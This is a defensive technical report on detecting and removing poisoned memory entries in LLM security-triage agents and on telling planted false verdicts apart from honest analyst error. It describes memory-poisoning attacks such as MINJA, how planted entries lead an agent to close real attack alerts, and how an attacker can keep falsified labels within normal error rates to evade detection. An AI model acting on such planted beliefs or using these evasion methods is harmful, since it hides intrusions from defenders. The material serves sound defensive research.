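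Ahad and colleagues claim to prove that nobody auditing the model's behaviour can distinguish the two causes, but this holds only if the auditor leaves memory unchanged. The simplest check is to rerun the task with memory switched off. The third method returned "memory ambiguous" every time, which should prompt an investigator to check the memory store. In 59 of 65 cases the agent's written reasoning cited the planted document, so a person reading it would have had a document to investigate. The 31 companies in Microsoft's findings were planting instructions, but the paper wrongly cites them as organisations caught in this cycle of retraining.

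Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, express the removal test as a score. In terms of a SOC, let $q^*$ be an alert, $y^*$ the verdict the agent gave, $M$ the memory and $m_i$ one entry in it:

$$\text{CMIS}(m_i) = h(q^*, y^*) - h\big(q^*,\, f(q^*, R(q^*, M \setminus \{m_i\}))\big)$$

The function $R$ searches the memory, $f$ is the agent, and $h$ is 1 if the verdict is harmful, such as closing a real attack, and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means that the agent gets the verdict right once the entry is removed. The search runs again after each removal, so the removed entry can be replaced by another that may repeat the same falsehood.

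Tan and colleagues tested the score on MINJA, the attack that plants faulty reasoning through ordinary queries, with a question-answering agent and a shopping agent. After they deleted the entries with the highest scores, the attack still succeeded in 28% to 48% of attempts. They then added a check for entries that contradict others with a similar meaning. The combination cut the attack's success rate from 50–83.3% to zero in five of six pairings of agent and model, and to 10% in the sixth. It worked this well only when the removal score counted for 60% of the total. At 40% or 80%, the attack still succeeded 19% to 40% of the time, so a team with a different memory might have to tune the weight itself.

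The method stopped working when planted entries made up about a quarter of the memory, because each one still had others to support it. Planted entries are unlikely to reach that share of a SOC's whole memory, but the few entries about a domain that an attacker registered could all be false. The hunter can then reverse the test by adding each entry alone to an empty memory. Any entry that makes the agent close the attack alert is a copy of the false belief, however many others there are.

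### Chance results and the price of a rerun

A removal test, which reruns an alert without one of the retrieved entries, can mislead because a language model can reach different verdicts on the same alert. Suppose a false note leads an agent to close the alert for a particular attack in 80% of runs, and the agent retrieved nine unrelated entries along with the note. If defenders remove one unrelated entry and rerun the alert three times, the agent will escalate at least twice by chance 10.4% of the time. If they test all nine this way, there is a 63% chance that at least one looks like the cause. Ten more runs for each suspected entry would settle the question, because removing an unrelated entry would produce eight or more escalations less than once in 10,000 such tests.

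The cost of the test depends mostly on whether the system logged which entries the agent retrieved. AIDA, the system that investigates alerts with several agents, costs about $0.11 per alert. If the log shows that the agent retrieved ten entries, the test takes three runs with the full memory and three with each entry removed, for a total of 33 runs and about $3.63. Without the log, testing all 600 entries would take 1,803 runs and cost about $198 for one alert. Tan and colleagues rebuild missing logs by running the search again, but that search may return different entries if the memory has changed.

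A fair rerun also needs the same model version, and the logs and memory as they were when the agent first handled the alert. The team must block any tool that can take action, or the rerun could isolate a server over an old alert. If the agent no longer reaches its original verdict with the entry in place, the team can't use that alert to test the entry.

To test an exclusion, the team can instead run the detection rule without it over whatever logs remain and investigate the matches.

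### A hunt through 600 entries

Suppose a company learns in June that an intruder was in its network from 1 March to 31 May. Its triage agent holds 600 notes and lessons, which the agent and the analysts saved at an even pace over the past year. The log shows which alerts each entry influenced. The figures are invented, except for AIDA's cost.

| Step | Entries left | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Export all notes and lessons | 600 | A few minutes |
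| Keep those that could help dismiss a serious alert | 180 | 3 hours, if software sorts them and an analyst spends a minute on each one it keeps |
| Keep those saved or edited during the intrusion | 45 | One database query |
| Set aside those that an independent source confirms | 12 | 7.5 hours at ten minutes each |
| Rerun 20 alerts per entry, three times with it and three times without | 3 | 1,440 runs, or $158 |
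| Reopen the 14 cases in which the verdict changed | 1 | 7 hours at half an hour each |

The three entries left after the reruns are the scanner note, a note about a test server and a lesson about a file-sharing service. Six of the 14 cases involve the scanner note, including the probing in May. The other eight are harmless, because the test server and the file-sharing service are what the entries claim. When the agent ran without them, it escalated those alerts because it lacked the local knowledge the entries supplied.

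A changed verdict shows that an entry affects the agent's decisions, but the entry may still be true. For example, the accurate note about the nightly backup would change a verdict every night. So the hunter can't skip the earlier steps and test every entry. Rerunning 20 alerts for each of the 600 entries would cost $7,920, which many companies could afford. But if a third of the entries were useful and each changed ten verdicts, analysts would need 1,000 hours to review 2,000 reopened cases, compared with 17.5 hours in the shorter hunt.

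The date filter saves time, but it would miss an entry that the intruder planted in January, before the first known sign of the break-in. Extending the window back by three months would add 45 entries and 7.5 hours of source checks. The extra work is reasonable if the start date is uncertain, since an attacker who builds a harmless record may begin well in advance. An entry's date is weak evidence on its own, because a quarter of all honest entries also date from the three months of the intrusion.

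The second step can go wrong if the software misjudges what an entry could excuse. Analysts could check a random 42 of the 420 entries it set aside. If five of the 420 were planted, the sample would have about a 41% chance of including at least one.

### Copy, disable, observe, delete

The first step after finding the scanner note is to copy it to somewhere the agent can't search. The copy should include the note's full history, the entries and cases derived from it, and the list of alerts it influenced. Deleting the note immediately would destroy evidence and could break something.

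The team then disables the entry, so the agent no longer retrieves it but anyone can restore it. If the team suspects several entries, it should test them all before disabling any, as Tan and colleagues do, because disabling one changes what the agent retrieves in the remaining tests.

Some entries mix a false claim with a true one, and disabling them loses both. The recovery procedures tested in *memorywire* couldn't remove an instruction hidden in a legitimate memory without losing the legitimate part, so its recovery tool holds such entries for a person to review. The reviewer can write a new entry with only the confirmed fact and its source. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) also finds that poisoned and useful memories are hard to separate, and proposes exposing the poisoned ones with weak, indirect prompts. Its tests involve general-purpose agents.

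While the entry is disabled, the team watches for returning false alarms and for signs that the belief has come back. How long to watch depends on how often the agent used the entry. If the agent used it every ten days on average, a month of watching has a 95% chance of including at least one relevant alert. If the agent used it five times a year, a month would pass without a relevant alert about two times in three, and the team would learn more by rerunning old alerts. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 310 memory-poisoning cases for general-purpose agents, suggests testing both whether the false content is gone and whether harmless memories survived the repair, since each case specifies both.

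The agent could relearn the belief if it summarizes a closed case again, so the team should correct the dispositions of the reopened cases before it deletes anything. It then deletes the entry, its indexed copies and whatever the agent derived from it. If poison has spread through much of the memory, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version instead of removing single entries. In either case, the team keeps the evidence copy because the investigation still has to establish whether someone planted the entry or made an honest mistake.

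## How can deliberate poisoning be told apart from analyst error?

A false entry can read the same whether an attacker planted it or an analyst made a mistake. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to know how often honest analysts get alerts wrong. Researchers have measured this only a few times, with small groups.

### How often honest analysts are wrong

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 analysts at a European SOC each triaged the same six real alarms from the SOC's own systems. Of the 72 decisions, 60 were right, nine were wrong and three were blank. Two of the alarms came from real attacks, and the analysts called them false alarms in four of 24 decisions (17%). With so few decisions, the team's true rate could be from about 7% to 36%. The analysts had only about five minutes per alarm and couldn't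 consult colleagues, so they may do better in their normal work.

The errors clustered even in this small test. One analyst made three of the nine errors, and two alarms accounted for six. The answer key is also uncertain, because the paper lists one alarm as false but calls it true in a footnote. If the footnote is right, the share of correct decisions falls from 83% to 75%.

Moosmann and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise by Kersten and colleagues, in which four analysts judged ten alerts each and got 36 of 40 right. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of security agents, gives a detection rate of 85–90% for second-tier analysts, which would mean they miss 10–15% of real attacks. The only source it gives is "SOC operational data", so the figure is hard to rely on.

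Sometimes an alert has no clear right answer. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) compares the verdicts of a language-model assistant and six analysts on 108 tickets at a university SOC, and finds that they matched on 72. On seven tickets the assistant's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. The researchers classed one of these as a clear mistake by the assistant and the other six as judgement calls. The analysts had seen the assistant's draft, so people working separately might disagree more often. Chen and colleagues, whose REFINE system learns from analysts' verdicts, accept that two analysts may legitimately label the same alert differently, but they assume that nobody has manipulated the labels.

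A high rate of agreement can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose two analysts each escalate ten of 1,000 alerts, but only four of these are the same. They agree on 98.8% of the alerts, because both dismiss nearly everything, but on only four of the 16 that either of them escalated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example $p_e$ is 98.02%, so kappa is about 0.39, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) reports the same effect among people reviewing software flaws, who agreed on 98.3% of one tool's alerts but had a low kappa.

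Some datasets exclude alerts that analysts disagreed about. *Carbon Filter* (2024), which sorts alerts automatically, had several analysts review each alert in one of its datasets and removed the alerts they labeled differently. This makes the training data cleaner, but an investigator would want to know which alerts honest experts disagree about.

### Five signs and their innocent explanations

**Errors on one host, account or rule.** An attacker needs particular alerts dismissed, so the false verdicts should be concentrated on those alerts. Honest mistakes can also be concentrated on difficult alerts. In *Cry Wolf*, Roden and Layman (2020) had 51 people, who were not necessarily SOC analysts, judge simulated alerts about logins from two distant cities. On average, about 75% of them classified an alert correctly, but only 16% of one group got the hardest alert right. Repeated identical verdicts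 may also be correct. In the university SOC, analysts closed 15 tickets from a single rule as benign after the assistant had labelled them uncertain, because they knew that students often run the kind of network tunnel the rule detects.

An attacker using a stolen analyst account leaves false verdicts under one name. But honest mistakes can also cluster under a few names. Two analysts handled 81 of the university's 108 tickets, so they would probably have made most of the mistakes. The investigator should therefore compare analysts' error rates, not their error counts. An analyst who relies too much on a language model, which worried Thurner and colleagues' interviewees, could also end up with an agent's mistakes under their name.

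**Errors shortly before an intrusion.** An attacker would want the false belief in place before they need it. However, a team that has just found an intrusion searches the preceding weeks most closely, so it will also find more honest mistakes there. Verdicts can also change for good reasons. Chen and colleagues give the example of a known threat that analysts used to escalate but can now dismiss because the company's firewall blocks it.

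Traffic labelled as legitimate in its own contents, such as a text field that identifies the sender as an approved scanner, suggests that somebody wanted to mislead the reader. It could also come from a forgotten test or a badly configured tool. At the supercomputing centre, for instance, the source that most persistently looked like an attacker was a colleague's undocumented scanner.

**A clear beneficiary.** An entry is more suspicious if it helps the intruder the team has just found, though most exclusions would help some intruder. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe a Sigma rule that detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks on Windows. In December 2022 a maintainer made it ignore machine accounts, which would help an intruder using one. The maintainer's note gives an ordinary reason for the change: Microsoft Defender upgrades set off the rule by deleting and recreating such tasks.

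A poor explanation is not a useful sign of poisoning. In Moosmann and colleagues' test, only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a valid explanation, and a careful saboteur would write a convincing one.

### Four wrong closures out of ten

The first of these signs can be turned into a calculation. Suppose analysts wrongly close 3% of alerts from real attacks, and a review finds that they wrongly closed four of the ten such alerts on one host. If each error is independent, the chance of four or more is

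$$P(X \ge 4) = \sum_{k=4}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.03^k\, 0.97^{10-k} \approx 0.00015$$

If each alert has a 3% chance of being wrongly closed by mistake, independently of the others, the chance of at least four wrong closures among a given host's ten alerts is about one in 6,800. Such a host is weaker evidence of sabotage if reviewers found it by searching 5,000 hosts with ten alerts each, because they should expect about 0.7 hosts like this by chance and have a 52% chance of finding at least one. Requiring five wrong closures would cut the expected number to 0.03, but an attacker could then get away with four.

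The result depends heavily on the 3%, which is an assumption:

| Share of real attacks wrongly closed | Where the rate comes from | Hosts with four or more wrong closures by chance, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Assumed | 0.7 |
| 6% | Twice the assumed rate | 10 |
| 17% | The two real attacks in Moosmann and colleagues' test | About 350 |
| 40% | Within the range of a language model in Canale's simulation | About 3,090 |

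The last row matters for teams whose agent closes alerts itself. In Canale's simulated company, a language model closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it part of an attack. For an agent with that error rate, four wrong closures out of ten would be normal.

A team can estimate how often its own analysts miss attacks by planting simulated ones among the real alerts, a method that *SAIBERSOC* (2020) developed for measuring SOC performance. If analysts missed six of 200 planted attacks, the true rate would probably lie between 1.4% and 6.4%. Even after 200 tests, the expected number of chance hosts could be anywhere from 0.04 to 13.

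The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and they usually aren't. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* gives evidence of this for language models. Each of its five methods missed at least 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, all five would have caught at most about 17 of the alerts on average, but they all caught 32 and all missed 26.

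Clustering of this kind makes repeated honest errors on the same host far more common. Suppose 2% of the hosts behave in unusual ways that make their alerts hard to judge, and analysts wrongly close 25% of the real attacks on them. If the average across all hosts stays at 3%, about 23 of the 5,000 hosts would have four or more wrong closures without any deliberate poisoning.

Many teams couldn't do this calculation, because few have ten alerts from real attacks on any one host. It suits a large provider that monitors many companies.

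### Three tests for bad labels

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have developed more general ways to find unreliable labels. Three well-known methods work differently, but all are much better at finding careless errors than labels that an attacker has carefully falsified.

Dawid and Skene published a model in 1979 for cases where several people judge the same items and nobody knows the right answers. It gives each analyst $j$ a table of error rates $\pi^{(j)}_{kl}$, the chance that the analyst records verdict $l$ when the truth is $k$. If $p_k$ is the overall share of alerts whose truth is $k$, and $l_{ij}$ is analyst $j$'s verdict on alert $i$, then

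$$P(y_i = k \mid \text{all verdicts}) \propto p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k\, l_{ij}}$$

where $y_i$ is the truth about the alert. The method starts with a guess such as the majority verdict, estimates each analyst's error rates from it, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the answers stop changing. It gives less weight to an analyst who often disagrees with reliable colleagues.

The model needs several verdicts on the same alerts, while most SOC alerts get one. It also assumes that analysts' errors are independent given an alert's true label. Staged evidence breaks this assumption because it misleads everyone at once. On Roden and Layman's hardest alert, a majority of three participants would have been wrong about 93% of the time, and the model would tend to lower its reliability estimate for the one who was right.

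A thief with a stolen account can also keep its errors within the range expected of an honest analyst. Suppose the analyst has judged 100 attack alerts and wrongly closed three, and the thief then wrongly closes two new ones. The account now has five errors in 102 alerts. If every honest analyst has a 3% error rate, about 19% of them would make at least five errors in that many alerts.

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in a 2021 paper of that name, needs only one label per item. It trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest, so that each prediction comes from a model that hasn't seen that item's label. For each class $j$ it then sets a threshold:

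$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

Here $X_j$ is the set of items labelled $j$, and $\hat{p}(j \mid x)$ is the predicted probability that item $x$ belongs to class $j$. The method marks an item's label as a probable error if the label is not $j$ but $\hat{p}(j \mid x)$ reaches $t_j$.

This works well when a few wrong labels sit among many correct ones. It assumes that the chance of a mislabel depends only on the item's true class, whereas an attacker chooses exactly which items to mislabel. On the remote-access alerts, someone had placed 20 false "benign" labels against two honest "malicious" ones. A model trained without one of the honest labels would estimate about a 95% chance that the alert was benign. If $t_j$ for "benign" were 90%, the method would flag the two honest labels as the mistakes. An attacker who adds only one or two false labels to a pattern that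 analysts rarely see would have the same advantage on a smaller scale.

Nelson and colleagues proposed the third test in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They train the filter with and without a new item $x$ and compare its accuracy on a separate set of messages:

$$\Delta(x) = \text{Acc}(T \cup \{x\}) - \text{Acc}(T)$$

where $T$ is the existing training data. If adding the item harms accuracy enough, they reject it. The test caught emails stuffed with ordinary words, which made the filter block legitimate mail of all kinds. It failed to separate normal emails from an attack aimed at blocking one particular future message, because that attack barely changed the results on the other messages.

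The test therefore works only if the comparison set is labeled correctly and includes the kind of case the poison will harm. The set won't include such a case if the false lesson is that a single new domain is safe.

All three methods look for labels that stand out from a pattern, but an attacker who needs only one alert dismissed may not leave any that do. With a 3% error rate and ten attack alerts per host, 26% of hosts with no planted closures would still have at least one attack alert closed by mistake, so a host with a single planted closure would be among about 1,300 others with wrong closures.

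### Starting from a low prior

The probability that a suspicious finding is sabotage depends on how likely sabotage was beforehand. Suppose there is a one-in-20 chance that an attacker is corrupting verdicts on one of the 5,000 hosts, and that such an attack produces four or more wrong closures half the time. The expected number of sabotaged hosts found by the search is then 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, compared with 0.7 innocent ones, so a flagged host has about a 3% chance of having been sabotaged. If honest errors cluster as in the earlier example, the expected number of innocent hosts rises to 23 and the chance falls to 0.1%. Ignoring the low starting probability is called the base-rate fallacy, which *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) discusses for attack detection.

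Further evidence can overcome this. As with the furniture shop's alerts, the investigator multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. Suppose the account that closed the alerts had logged in from an unknown device just beforehand, and that this happens in 60% of sabotage cases and 2% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is then 30. Suppose also that the source message for the "approved scanner" claim came from the scanning address itself, and that this has a ratio of 20.

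| What the investigator knows | Chance of sabotage if errors are independent | Chance of sabotage if errors cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more wrong closures on the host | 3% | 0.1% |
| Also, a login from an unknown device | 51% | 3% |
| Also, a claim that came from the scanning address | 95% | 40% |

The ratios are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. Even so, the table shows that account logs and source messages can be much more informative than another count of errors. The evidence in them may still have an innocent explanation. The analyst may have bought a new laptop, or a contractor may have set its scanner to identify itself that way. Calling the analyst and the contractor would settle most of this within an hour, as long as the investigator doesn't take the contact details from the suspect message.

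Clean account logs are weaker evidence. With the same figures, the absence of an unknown device would cut the odds of sabotage by a factor of only about 2.5. A clean login history makes a stolen account less likely, but the history would also be clean if an outsider had misled an honest analyst with staged evidence or if an insider had logged in from their usual device.

### Does intent matter?

A security team has to disable a false entry whether it was planted or a mistake, so there is a good case for doing that before investigating which it was. Attackers can exploit honest mistakes they had nothing to do with, and waiting for proof of sabotage would leave the entry in use. *Carbon Filter* takes this approach with alerts. It groups similar alerts and dismisses those that match a group's normal profile. If a malicious alert turns up in a group, the system marks the group as contaminated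 and sends all its later alerts for further scoring, without establishing how the malicious alert got there. Analysts who expect an accusation after every mistake may also stop reporting mistakes, which would make bad entries harder to find.

The argument for finding the cause is that it changes what else the team has to do. After an honest mistake, the team can correct the entry and fix whatever misled the analyst. Moosmann and colleagues found that the analysts they studied often had the information they needed but struggled to find it, so better displays might prevent similar errors. If the entry was planted, an attacker has a way to influence the agent, and deleting that entry alone would only warn them. The team also has to look for stolen accounts, other planted entries and whatever the false belief was meant to hide.

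Intent matters most when a false entry hasn't yet hidden an attack. An honest mistake then needs only a correction, but a planted entry may be the only sign of an attack that hasn't started. If the entry has already hidden a real attack, the team must investigate that attack either way, and the cause affects only how much further it looks, such as whether it checks the analysts' own accounts.

Even a small chance of sabotage can justify an investigation. If a full intrusion investigation takes 40 hours and missing an intruder would do as much harm as losing 4,000 hours of work, investigating is worthwhile once the chance of sabotage exceeds 1%. Whether the flagged host exceeds that threshold depends on how much honest errors cluster, which few teams have measured. Checking the account's logins and the entry's source takes minutes, so a team can do that for every false entry that could have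 hidden a serious attack and save the full investigation for those where the checks find something.
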